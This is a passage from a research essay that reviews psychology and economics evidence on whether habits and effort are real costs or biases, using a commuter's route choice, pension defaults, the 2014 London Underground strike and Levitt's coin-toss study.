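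Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, adapted the method to AI advice. People looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong, and an explanation could make its answer easier to check. The 76 participants in the discounting experiment valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the maze was harder. They would thus give up more for help that spared them more thinking, as one would expect if they were trying to avoid thinking.

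Effort discounting measures effort in the same units as reward, which any estimate of φ needs. But people have no established habit of doing the 1-back task, so the money they give up to do it instead of a harder task measures their aversion to difficulty rather than to breaking a habit.

### Drifting toward the easier option

*Demand-selection* experiments observe which of two options people come to prefer, without using money. Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool (2026), in *Switching Between Cognitive Control States?*, showed students two decks of cards on a screen. Choosing a deck produced 12 trials of a Stroop task, in which students had to identify a drawing of an animal and ignore the animal name printed over it. The name matched the drawing on some trials and conflicted with it on others, as when DOG was printed over a bird. Each student chose a deck 180 times, and nobody told them how the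 decks differed.

| | Easier deck | Harder deck | Students | Choices of the easier deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 2 switches between matching and conflicting trials | 9 switches | 64 | 57.8% |
| Experiment 2 | 2 conflicting trials out of 12 | 10 conflicting trials out of 12 | 86 | 56.6% |

These preferences are modest, and about a third of the students in each experiment did not share them. But existing habits can't easily explain them, because the computer randomly assigned which deck was easier. A tendency to repeat early choices would have favoured the two decks equally.

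Saving time does not explain the first result either. Responses took 910 milliseconds on average with the low-switch deck and 916 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the easier deck saved about 0.4 seconds per set of 12 trials, so impatience may have contributed to that result.

### Planning, payment and capacity

A person who avoids a hard task may dislike it or may be unable to do it well. Kool, Gershman and Cushman, in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, studied how people decide when planning is worth the effort. Their 98 participants played a game in which they travelled to one of three planets to collect points. On easy trials they chose a spaceship that flew straight to a planet. On hard trials they first chose a space station, which determined the spaceships they could take next. Both kinds of trial offered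 the same planets and rewards.

Players planned less on the hard trials and relied more on repeating actions that had been rewarded before. Kool and colleagues conclude that people treat complex planning as costly. But players had only two seconds for each choice, and some may have been unable to think two steps ahead in that time. Such a limit would produce the same result.

Payment provides a better test. Otto and colleagues cite many experiments in which larger rewards improve performance on tasks where people must override automatic responses, and people make fewer Stroop errors when money is at stake. When Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people more money for correct answers, they accepted an AI's mistakes less often. Kool and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which higher rewards led people to plan more, but only when planning was likely to earn more than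 habit.

These results count against a fixed ceiling on how far people can diverge from their default in each task. In Piray and Daw's model of the Stroop task, which attributes errors to a default of reading the word, doubling the reward raises accuracy from 65% to 93%. Accuracy of 65% requires a divergence of 0.47 nats from the default, and 93% requires 1.27. Unless the larger reward itself raised their capacity, someone who reaches 93% could already have diverged by 1.27 nats at the smaller reward, so a ceiling of 0.47 can't explain the earlier errors.

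A person who becomes more accurate when paid more was not necessarily avoiding something unpleasant before. On Piray and Daw's account, λ depends on the precision of neurons, and a higher reward improves accuracy simply because it outweighs the default more strongly. The improvement would be the same if φ were 0. Payment could also draw attention away from daydreaming without changing the person's total capacity. Errors that persisted however much a researcher paid would be stronger evidence of a limit, though they would not rule out a real cost as well.

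### How effort feels

David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, point out that experiments on effort often record people's choices without asking how they feel. They combined 170 studies that did ask, in which 4,670 people carried out 358 tasks. Some sorted sounds at a computer, fighter pilots flew simulated missions, and surgeons operated on real patients. Afterwards they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that includes ratings from 0 to 100 of how hard they had to work and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they felt.

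Across tasks, each extra point of effort came with 0.85 more points of frustration on average (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). This relationship was weaker in studies from Asia, but none of the other characteristics of people and tasks that David and colleagues tested clearly changed it. Average frustration was only 34.6, so a typical task was not very unpleasant.

Because this comparison is between tasks, something else, such as repeated failure, could make a task seem both effortful and frustrating. David and colleagues found almost the same slope, 0.88, after adjusting for ten features of the tasks and participants, but they could not adjust for everything. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone is thinking. They also doubt whether the studies covered thinking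 that people choose to do, for which theories of motivation predict that more effort goes with less unpleasantness.

*Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* gives some support to the second objection. It found that effort a task demanded was associated with negative feelings, while effort people chose to give was associated with positive ones. The commuter might therefore mind taking route B more if the city closed route A than if she had decided to explore.

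Effort and discomfort can also change differently during a single task. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both while they worked on a demanding memory task. Effort ratings tended to fall as the task went on, while discomfort rose. Changes in the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46, so changes in one account for only about a fifth of the variation in changes in the other. Of the two, only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task.

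*Bumpy ride ahead* also cites physical evidence from studies in which the prospect of effort affected the muscle used for frowning and the electrical conductance of the skin. It adds that these studies did not measure conscious feelings. A frown is a sign of a negative reaction, but we still need people's own reports to know how bad the experience is.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of leaving a habit. In the meta-analysis, effort was linked to frustration about as strongly in people who had trained for the task as in people who had not, so familiar work can feel bad when it is hard. To measure how unpleasant a change of routine is in itself, researchers would have to record stress or mood during familiar and unfamiliar actions of equal difficulty, such as the commuter's usual drive and an equally easy new one.

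### Whether effort follows KL divergence

Even if effort is a real cost, the KL penalty measures it only if the penalty rises with effort. Otto and colleagues describe a theory in which effort is proportional to the KL divergence between a person's initial beliefs about which response is right and the more definite beliefs they end with. Settling on one of two equally likely responses gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and settling on one of four gives 1.39 nats. Under this theory, tasks with more possible responses should feel harder.

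The N-back task shows why this theory does not directly support a penalty on policies. Every level has only two responses, "match" and "no match". If half of the letters match, a person who always answers correctly has a divergence of 0.69 nats from their average behaviour at both 1-back and 3-back, even though 3-back takes more effort.

Otto and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the divergence in the brain's activity instead. They trained artificial neural networks to do the 1-back and 2-back tasks and compared the activity before and after each letter appeared. The divergence was larger for 2-back, because that network also had to store a letter it would need on the next trial. This could explain the extra effort of 2-back, but the extra divergence is in memory, so a penalty on the person's choices would not include it.

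The simulations were also consistent with two rival theories. One attributes effort to blocking out other activities that would interfere with the task, and the other to the energy needed to reach and sustain unusual patterns of brain activity. Otto and colleagues propose calculating all three measures from recordings of people's brain activity and seeing which best predicts their ratings of effort.

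A KL penalty with a fixed default fits the second deck experiment but not the first. If the default is always to read the word, people must depart from it whenever word and picture conflict. The harder deck in the second experiment had five times as many conflicting trials, and people avoided it, as the penalty predicts. In the first experiment, both decks had six conflicting trials out of 12, so the total divergence would have been about the same, but people still preferred one deck. The penalty can explain this preference only if the default changes from trial to trial, for example by following whatever the person has just done.

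*Policy compression* provides the most direct comparison with something measurable. This is the theory that people simplify their behaviour by letting it depend less on the situation, and Lai and Gershman's finding that people with more complex policies respond more slowly comes from this work. Their model of response time has two main ingredients:

- **The log ratio, ln( π(a|s) / P(a) ).** This compares how likely the person is to take an action in the present situation with how often they take it overall. Its average is the KL divergence.
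- **The entropy of the policy.** This is high when the person is undecided, which should also slow them down.

If we use the commuter's habitual 10% as the overall frequency of B, the log ratio at her predicted policy is 1.51 when she takes B and −0.49 when she takes A, so the model predicts she will take longer to decide on B. If she later settles on B for every trip, the log ratio rises to 2.30 but the entropy falls from 0.69 to zero, so her decisions could become slower or faster.

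Lai and Gershman included entropy because KL alone could not explain their data. In some conditions, people's policies became more complex as they learned the task, while their responses kept getting faster. So with practice, a person can depart further from their average behaviour in less time.

As the theory predicts, people rely more on their most frequent actions when they have less time or more to remember. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* uses deadlines in a task where one "safety action" has a higher value across situations than the others, and predicts that people in a hurry will fall back on it. Such experiments can show that complex behaviour takes time, but people can take longer over a choice without minding.

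A related measure is even associated with enjoyment. Otto and colleagues cite evidence that people become more absorbed in a task when its outcomes depend more closely on what they do, as measured by the mutual information between actions and outcomes. Mutual information is an average KL divergence, though not the one in the commuter's penalty. Still, the evidence suggests that more information does not always mean more discomfort.

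### Repetition without a felt cost

If the commuter's habit is *value-free repetition*, which every trip on route A strengthens regardless of how the trip went, she may not feel any reluctance to take route B.

In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a model that separates this tendency from the pursuit of reward. They gave 140 students a simpler version of the space game, with two pairs of spaceships and two planets. In each pair, one ship went to each planet. Only students who understood this, rather than just repeating rewarded choices, could apply what they learned with one pair to the other.

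For the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80% of the time, and the other group saw the pairs alternate 80% of the time. Both groups then played 125 trials with an even mixture of repeats and alternations. In these later trials, the students who had seen mostly alternating pairs planned more, by 0.4 standard deviations. They had learned to plan in a setting where planning was worthwhile, as we would expect if people weigh the benefits of planning against some cost.

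The model had two terms for "stickiness", which made a student more likely to choose the same spaceship or press the same key again regardless of reward. It fitted the choices much worse without them. The students who were used to alternation were less inclined to repeat the same spaceship, by 0.34 standard deviations, so stickiness can depend on experience even though the model treats it as independent of reward.

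The calculation includes stickiness as a bonus for repeating an action, but the bonus only describes behaviour. A commuter may choose as if route A carried a bonus without getting any pleasure from A or feeling any discomfort on B.

The students' behaviour is consistent with a mixture of planning effort and plain repetition. The commuter's penalty could also be a mixture, with a different normative share for each part. If a quarter of it were real effort and the rest were repetition, φ for the whole penalty would be 0.25, well below the 0.58 above which moving her entirely to B would make her worse off. If the effort were all in the planning, an assistant that planned the route would remove that quarter.

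### From felt effort to a loss in welfare

Willingness to pay is itself a choice, so the bias being studied may affect it, as with the commuter's offer for a self-driving car. If a researcher asked how much she would want for taking B every day, and she answered by maximising the regularised objective, she would ask for at least 0.8 units a trip whether φ is 0 or 1.

Effort discounting is less prone to this problem because people try the tasks before they put a price on them. Discomfort is also linked to willingness to repeat a task, which suggests that these choices reflect how people felt. But people may still overestimate how bad the next round will be. Reports of feelings are also an imperfect check, since Otto and colleagues note that a task's context biases both effort ratings and choices about effort.

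Another difficulty is that people seek out effort. Millions play chess, and psychologists have long found that some people say they enjoy hard thinking more than others do. David and colleagues suggest that such activities are pleasant despite the effort, not because of it. They also describe experiments on "learned industriousness". In one, rats that had to run an alley five times for a reward later worked harder at pressing a lever than rats that had to run it once. This could mean that rewarding effort makes it less unpleasant, but the rats' behaviour does not show how they felt.

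If effort has benefits as well as drawbacks, an assistant that removes the effort may remove both. Radboud University quotes Bijleveld, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, as arguing that generative AI can spare people annoying mental work but may leave them with less rewarding results. That loss matters more when writing a wedding speech than when choosing a route to work.

Felt effort could also be a signal that attention might be more useful elsewhere, as the opportunity-cost theory holds, rather than a measure of loss. Otto and colleagues point out that this theory explains the N-back results only if harder levels leave less room for daydreaming, since daydreaming is presumably worth the same at every level. They also discuss states of "flow", in which people concentrate closely with little sense of effort. The strength of the feeling is therefore a poor guide to how much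 mental work someone is doing.

Strain can be unpleasant even if it is only a signal. If the commuter feels strained while she plans a route and has nothing better to think about, she loses no opportunity, but the strain is still a small loss if feelings count as part of welfare. The size of that loss need not equal λ times the divergence, because λ measures only how strongly she is drawn to her habit. To count the strain, an assistant would have to ask her about it while she was planning, and again on the road if it had planned the route for her.

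## What happens when people are moved off their defaults

Economists have also studied what happens to people after an employer, a strike or a coin toss moves them off their usual choice. In most of these cases, people switch options rather than take on a harder task, so the cases are closer to the commuter's situation than the laboratory experiments are.

### Pension defaults

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement plan that employees pay part of their salary into, often with matching contributions from the employer. The employer sets a default contribution rate for employees who don't choose one. Employees can change their rate by filling in a form, but a new default still changes how much many of them save.

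In Goldin and Reck's model, an employee compares her preferred rate x\* with the default d, and opts out if

u(x\*) − u(d) > γ

where u is the value she places on a contribution rate and γ is her as-if cost of opting out. Her welfare after opting out is u(x\*) − φγ. The employer's matching rules help an economist to estimate u and γ. At the firm Goldin and Reck analyse, the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar the employee contributes, up to 6% of salary. Employees cluster at 6%, and the size of the cluster shows how strongly they respond to the price of saving. The cluster at the default then shows how much value they give up to avoid opting out. As with the commuter, these choices leave φ open.

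About 40% of employees behave as though opting out were free. For the rest, the average as-if cost is $3,386 for someone on the median salary of $40,000. The average across all employees is $2,028, or about 5% of that salary.

Goldin and Reck compare two policies. The employer can set the default at 6%, the rate the fewest employees opt out of, or require every employee to choose a rate. The table gives the average loss under each policy, as a share of salary, compared with an ideal in which everyone gets their preferred rate without doing anything.

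| Normative share φ | Default of 6% | Everyone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

A 6% default leaves some employees with a rate they would not have picked, which costs them a little whatever φ is. If everyone must choose, nobody has the wrong rate, but everybody bears the real part of the opt-out cost. For small φ, this is about φ times 5% of salary, so the two policies break even when φ is about 0.08. At that point, the real cost to the median employee is $162, or 8% of the as-if cost. An earlier draft by Goldin and Reck put the break-even φ between 0.06 and 0.09.

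Goldin and Reck suspect that the true share is below 8%. The median employee earns about $19 an hour, so $162 is more than eight hours' pay, while the form usually takes less than an hour. Even if reading about the options brought the total to two hours, she would have to value her time at about $80 an hour for the cost to reach $162. This calculation leaves out how unpleasant the task is, and they accept that people might pay more than their wage to avoid thinking about pensions.

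Requiring a choice is also the riskier policy. Under a 6% default, the employees who opt out mostly have low as-if costs, so it matters little how much of those costs is real. Requiring a choice also affects the tenth of employees whose as-if costs exceed 15% of salary, and it leaves them much worse off if those costs are real.

The case for requiring a choice also assumes that people choose well. In Goldin and Reck's calculations, if employees who choose for themselves save on average about 7% less than they should, requiring a choice is not the best policy even when φ is 0.

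### How stable the best default is

The best default looks less sensitive to φ in an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2011), which fitted several explanations of default effects to data from three companies. Two of these were inattention and present bias, which makes people give too little weight to later benefits. (In Goldin and Reck's terms, someone who counts future benefits at 70% of their value has a φ of 0.7.) Under both explanations, the best default tended to be the highest contribution the employer matches, and counting as-if costs in full or discounting them by 99% made little difference.

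The two papers agree more than they seem to. When Goldin and Reck consider only defaults between 0 and 15% of salary, 6% is best for every value of φ. Their answer depends on φ only when the employer can also make everyone choose their own rate. The same distinction applies to an assistant. If the commuter can easily ignore a suggestion, she will mostly follow it when the as-if cost is low, so an error about φ does little damage. If the assistant drives her by route B every day, she incurs that cost even on days when it is high, so the same error can do more damage.

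Bernheim and colleagues also question the size of the as-if cost, doubting that a typical employee would turn down even $100 for filling in the form, let alone several thousand. They favour anchoring as an explanation, meaning that people's idea of a sensible rate shifts toward the default. Adding anchoring to the model improved the fit slightly and cut the average as-if cost of opting out to $54. Most of the $2,028 may therefore reflect a changed view of what to save, which makes Goldin and Reck's 8% a share of an uncertain total.

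Anchoring makes welfare harder to judge, however, because the default changes what an employee wants. If her choices under every default count equally, we can conclude little about which default is best. Bernheim and colleagues suggest judging welfare by the choices she would make with no anchor. By that standard, the default hardly affects employees' welfare. The best default is then zero, because higher defaults cost employers and the government money.

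*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) gives a more general threshold. Suppose everyone has an as-if cost of $300 and people's preferred rates are spread evenly around the default. Those who keep the default lose between nothing and almost $300 by doing so. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the default and a person's preferred rate, so the average loss is a third of the maximum, or $100. Making them all choose would cost each of them φ × $300, which is less than $100 only if φ is below one third.

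The threshold is lower when many people already prefer the default. If half of those who keep the default prefer exactly that rate, the average loss drops to $50 and the threshold drops to one sixth. Many employees prefer the rate that earns the full match, which helps explain why Goldin and Reck's figure is as low as 8%. The commuter's threshold for a complete switch was 0.58, so an assistant can't apply the threshold from one decision to another.

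### Health insurance and housing

Health insurance is closer to a habit, because last year's plan usually becomes this year's default. Goldin and Reck report that two groups of economists estimated as-if switching costs in the thousands of dollars. The estimates fell to hundreds of dollars once the models allowed for inattention. The higher estimates had treated not looking at other plans as a cost of switching. An analyst might do the same with a commuter who does not check the traffic.

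*Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2021) studies the American programme of prescription drug insurance for older people. In its model, a person decides whether to switch plans only if she first pays attention to her options. Using claims data from 2007 to 2010, Heiss and colleagues found that people were more likely to pay attention when their plan had got worse or when their overspending in the previous year was more obvious. Even people who paid attention faced substantial switching costs, which mattered most for those less able or willing to choose carefully.

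Separating inattention from switching costs still does not determine φ. People may ignore their options because looking at them is tedious, and the remaining switching cost of hundreds of dollars could reflect either the real trouble of changing plans or a bias toward the current one.

People who reconsider their choices do not always choose better. According to a summary of the Medicare research, events that drew people's attention led to more switching and less overspending on average, but nearly a third of consumers still chose plans with even higher overspending. When Heiss and colleagues removed all switching costs in their model, choices improved only moderately. This suggests that for some people the obstacle is working out which plan is better, and an assistant that only pushed them to switch could leave them worse off.

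Better choices by some people can also hurt others. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell cite Benjamin Handel's research on adverse selection, in which people who expect high medical bills gather in the most generous insurance plans and drive up the price. Inertia keeps some healthier people in those plans, so helping everyone choose well can make the problem worse.

Moving house is a much larger disruption. Goldin and Reck point to studies that found large benefits for low-income families who moved to neighbourhoods with less crime or better schools. Many families stay put even when an equally affordable home is available in such a place. They may overestimate the trouble of moving or keep putting it off. But they would also have to pay for the move, find a home and leave their friends and neighbours, so much of the as-if cost could be real. A gain in school quality or income shows that the destination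 has a higher reward, which was already given in the commuter's case.

### The London Underground strike

A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 was close to the commuter's case. For two days, 171 of the network's 270 stations closed for at least part of the time, and many people had to find another way to work. When the stations reopened, anyone who preferred their old route could go back to it.

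*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used electronic travel card records to follow 18,113 commuters who had travelled during the morning rush hour on every normal working day in a four-week period. It compared those who departed from their usual journey during the strike with those who did not, both before and after the strike.

The disrupted commuters were 5.7 percentage points less likely than the others to make their usual journey after the strike. A second comparison used only people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Six working days after it ended, the share who had switched was 5.4 percentage points higher in the disrupted group. On average, disrupted commuters cut about 20 seconds from a 32-minute journey. If the whole saving went to the one in twenty who switched, each of them saved nearly seven minutes.

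Lack of information seems to explain at least part of this. The Underground map distorts distances, and the changes were generally larger among people whose stations were in its more distorted parts. People who used slower lines also seemed more likely to switch. The old route was poor evidence of what was best for these commuters, who learned something during the two days of disruption that they had not learned in years of following their habits.

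Larcom and colleagues then asked whether the effort of searching for a better route could justify keeping the old one. They estimate that saving 40 seconds a day for four years is worth about £380, so a rational commuter would have kept the old route only if trying another for one day cost more than that. They consider so high a cost implausible. Their estimate relies on a high value for travel time, taken from research into how commuting affects life satisfaction. The total saving is under 12 hours, which would be worth less than £150 at the after-tax pay they use, about £26,000 a year. That is still a lot for one experimental journey. Larcom and colleagues nevertheless softened their conclusion in the version published in 2017, which says only that search costs can't be the sole explanation.

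The estimates also depend on who counts as disrupted. The largest come from comparing people by what they did during the strike, but those who took a new route may have been readier to change anyway. Comparing commuters by whether their usual first or last station closed reduces this problem. By that measure, disruption lowered use of the old journey by only 0.9 percentage points and saved about 10 seconds. Larcom and colleagues argue that these estimates are too low, because people who had to change trains at a closed station are counted as unaffected. The true effect probably lies between the two sets of estimates.

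The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each disrupted commuter's journey, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. With an average saving of 40 seconds a day, the group as a whole would recover that time in 27 working days. But the savings went to about 5% of the commuters, and the rest only lost time. An assistant could avoid much of this loss by comparing the routes itself and disrupting only the people who stand to gain.

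### Letting a coin decide

Larger decisions are harder to study, because researchers can't order people to leave their jobs. For *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2016) set up a website where volunteers could let a virtual coin toss settle a decision they were struggling with. Heads generally meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. He collected 22,511 usable tosses on questions that ranged from ending a relationship to dyeing one's hair, and surveyed people two and six months later.

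People who had made a change were happier than those who had not, but they might also have differed in other ways. The coin toss avoids this problem because chance alone decided who got heads. After two months, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails, and after six months the gap was 21 points. Levitt divided the difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who had made a change. For instance, if heads raised average happiness by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale and the share making a change by 21 percentage points, the changes caused by the coin raised happiness by an average of 0.1/0.21, or about 0.48 points.

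His estimate of the average effect across all decisions was close to zero at two months and 0.48 points at six months. The six-month gain came entirely from important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, where it was about one standard deviation of reported happiness. He found no clear effect for minor decisions.

If φ is 1, people weigh rewards and costs correctly, so someone who cannot decide should be equally well off either way, just as a small shift toward B leaves the commuter no better off. Levitt's volunteers gained from being pushed toward major changes, which suggests that their reluctance exceeded the real cost of changing.

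But they may instead have judged the cost of leaving a job correctly and underestimated how much they would enjoy the next one. In that case their estimate of r was wrong, and φ could still be 1. The strike has the same ambiguity, since commuters who did not know about a faster route were mistaken about its reward. An assistant that knows the rewards would remove this kind of mistake, and any reluctance that remained might be a real cost.

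The volunteers were also unusual. Most came through media linked to *Freakonomics*, the economics brand that Levitt co-founded, and all were willing to toss a coin over a decision about their future. Many did not reply to the surveys; volunteers completed 13,935 at two months and 8,159 at six. To check for bias, Levitt also asked friends and relatives whom some volunteers had named. Among volunteers reported by these contacts to have followed the coin toss, 86% completed the two-month survey themselves, compared with 80% of those reported not to have. He concludes that the surveys probably exaggerate how many people followed the toss, but sees less reason to expect a large bias in the happiness results. The version published in 2021 reports the same gain at six months and adds that people whose toss came up for change were more satisfied with their decisions.

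The delay before the gain appeared could mean that change is costly at first. The coin affected only changes that people made within two months, so by the second survey most of these people had lived with the result for at least four months. But fewer people answered the second survey, and the estimates for individual decisions are imprecise, so the difference in timing is weak evidence by itself.

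### A cost that fades with repetition

If the commuter keeps taking B, it should become her habit, and the penalty should shrink. Suppose each trip by B closes 5% of the gap between its default probability d and certainty:

d ← d + 0.05 · (1 − d)

Starting from d = 0.1, the gap before her nth trip is 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 1, the penalty for definitely taking B on that trip is

−ln( 1 − 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ )

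Once d is close to 1, the penalty is almost equal to the gap and shrinks by about 5% per trip, so the total penalty is finite. The total is about 26.5 units, which is about the reward from 13 trips on the better road, and about half of it comes from the first ten trips.

The table assumes that φ is 1, the least favourable case for moving the commuter. In the last column, she makes her own choices and her default stays at 10%, so she gains 0.49 units on every trip.

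| Trip | Default for B before the trip | Penalty | Net value of the trip | Running total | Running total if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.93 | 0.07 | −0.23 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 19% | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.32 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 2.47 |
| 7 | 34% | 1.08 | 0.92 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| 8 | 37% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 4.03 | 3.95 |
| 20 | 66% | 0.41 | 1.59 | 20.56 | 9.88 |

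By the eighth trip, the gains from switching to B have made up for the initial loss. The earlier conclusion that always taking B would leave her 0.80 units worse off per trip holds only for the first trip. If she were moving house at the end of the week, an assistant should still not switch her to B, but over a year the initial loss is small compared with the gain.

The comparison understates how well the commuter would do if left alone, because her default would change too. She already takes B on 45% of trips, and if her default followed her average behaviour at the same rate, she would drift toward B without help. The total gains from moving her would then outweigh the losses only on about the 21st trip. Over the long run, the move would gain her about 4 units in total if φ is 1 and about 15 if φ is 0, because it only brings forward a change she was already making. On this account, her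 10% habit also can't have lasted long while B was the better road, so either B improved recently or her default does not follow her own trips.

The speed of the adjustment also matters, and the 5% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Under Piray and Daw's slower rule, which adds 0.01 to the odds of B with each trip, the move would not yield a net gain until about the 43rd trip, even compared with a commuter whose default stayed fixed. The penalty per trip would still approach zero, but so slowly that the total penalty would grow without limit.

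Evidence on how long real habits take to form is only a loose check on the two rules. Larcom and colleagues cite a review by the psychologists Wood and Neal for the view that habits take much longer than 48 hours to form, which is consistent with both rules. At 5% a trip, B would become the more likely default after 12 trips and reach 90% after 43, or nearly nine weeks of morning commutes. Under Piray and Daw's rule, B would reach even odds after 89 trips and 90% after 889. The break-even point could therefore come within two weeks or after two months.

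Bernheim and Mueller Gastell note recent evidence, from a longer period, that the default pension contribution rate may affect many workers only temporarily, which suggests that some people eventually leave a poor default by themselves. But opting out of a pension default is a single act with lasting benefits, so it has no chance to get easier with repetition. Its φ applies to paperwork done once, whereas the commuter's φ applies to every trip until the new road feels normal.

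Fast learning would also weaken the evidence from the strike. Suppose a commuter's default gives a 10% probability to a second route that is no better than her usual one. If each trip moved her default 5% of the way toward the route she took, two days of having to use the second route would raise that probability to 19%. This 9-point increase is larger than the effect Larcom and colleagues found, so their commuters could have changed routes without finding a better one. Under Piray and Daw's rule, the increase would be less than 2 points. Larcom and colleagues also observed that many people tried several routes after the strike before settling on one, which looks more like a search for a better route than repetition.

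The cost fades only if the new behaviour is regular. If an assistant sent the commuter by whichever road was faster each morning, and each was faster half the time, her default would settle near 50% for each. Every instruction to take a particular road would then carry a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69 units, however long she had followed the assistant's advice. At φ = 1, the assistant should therefore change her road for the day only when the time saved outweighs the disruption.

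## By what standard a habit counts as a mistake

People who leave a default often save time or report being happier, but these facts determine φ only once someone has decided what makes a person better off. That decision is a value judgement, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. An assistant could trust the choices the commuter makes under good conditions, ask what she would endorse on reflection, or ask how she feels once she has changed roads. Some economists reject all such attempts to separate what people really want from their mistakes.

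### Choices made under good conditions

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what those people choose. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, explains how to keep this principle when choices conflict, using a method he developed with Antonio Rangel. An analyst first discards choices that rest on a misunderstanding, then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The analyst leaves any other conflict unresolved. If someone would accept $3 for an object in one setting but hold out for $5 in another, the analyst concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

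The hard part is to define a mistake. If mistakes are choices that conflict with true preferences, and true preferences are whatever people choose when they make no mistakes, the definition is circular. Bernheim avoids this by separating direct judgements, about what people want for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get it. He defers to all direct judgements. A choice is a mistake only if it meets two conditions:

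- The person has misread her options or their consequences, given the information she has.
- She would choose another available option if she read them correctly.

In one of his examples, American visitors to Britain step in front of traffic because they look left out of habit, although they know that cars there come from the right. They would have waited if they had noticed the traffic, so stepping out was a mistake.

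The commuter could be mistaken in two ways. She may believe that A is quicker, which a factual question would reveal. Correcting that belief improves her estimate of the reward but doesn't determine φ. Or she may turn onto A without thinking, like the pedestrian, in which case her choice is no evidence that B would cost her anything. Suppose she drives on autopilot half the time and takes B on 10% of those mornings. Since she takes B on 45% of mornings overall, she must take it on 80% of the others. An assistant that discarded the autopilot mornings would infer that she favours B by four to one, rather than that she slightly prefers A.

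Even then, Bernheim's rule would not rank B above A, because she sometimes takes A when she is paying attention. The rule is more useful for comparing whole policies. In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) consider a planner with several candidate views of a person's welfare, and rank one policy above another if it is better on every view. In their terms, φ is the weight on the view that the commuter's pull toward habit is an unusual preference and not a bias. They allow this weight to be either a probability or a philosophical judgement. The commuter gains from every extra trip by B if φ is 0, but only until B makes up 45% of her trips if φ is 1. On both views, she should not take B less often than she does now, but the views differ on whether she should take it more often.

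The difficult case is a commuter who knows the journey times, is paying attention, has plenty of time and still takes A. Under Bernheim's test, this is not a mistake. He imagines an economist who learns that Norman never orders salad and concludes that Norman really prefers salad but avoids it out of habit. If Norman would keep the habit in every setting, Bernheim rejects the claim that salad would make Norman better off by his own judgement.

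This is a sensible defence against analysts who dismiss any choice they dislike as a habit, but it also favours a high φ. In Piray and Daw's account, the pull toward habit comes from the limited precision of neurons. Extra time and information would not remove that limit, so the resulting errors would persist under good conditions and an analyst would mistake them for preferences. An assistant should therefore look for settings where the habit is absent. If the commuter always takes the quicker of two similar roads in an unfamiliar city, her lean toward A at home is probably not a general taste for roads like A.

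### What she would endorse on reflection

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" to influence choices, aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) take this to mean the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. By this standard, φ is the share of the penalty that the commuter would still want to avoid after thinking it through.

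Even if she is sincere and has all the facts, her answer may depend on how she thinks it through. If someone tells her that ten minutes a day adds up to about 38 hours over 230 working days, she may call her habit a waste. If she instead pictures herself driving at half past seven, she may say that a road she doesn't have to think about is worth ten minutes.

Infante and colleagues describe a similar problem in the work of the statistician Leonard Savage. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000, and his own theory of rational choice rules out that combination. He restated the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, so that both choices depended on whether he would swap $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million.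 He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage had only consulted a third inclination and trusted it more than the other two. Other reflections might have led him to a different answer.

Another problem is that a much better-informed version of a person may want different things. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives the example of someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if she already had every piece of public information. That loss of desire is no guide to what is good for her now. Similarly, an unfamiliar road that tires the real commuter might be effortless for a commuter with a perfect memory for roads.

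An assistant can reduce these problems by asking the commuter about her habit in several ways and on different days. If she calls it a waste each time, that is good evidence for a low φ. If her answer changes with the question, reflection has not settled whether the habit is a waste.

### How she feels afterwards

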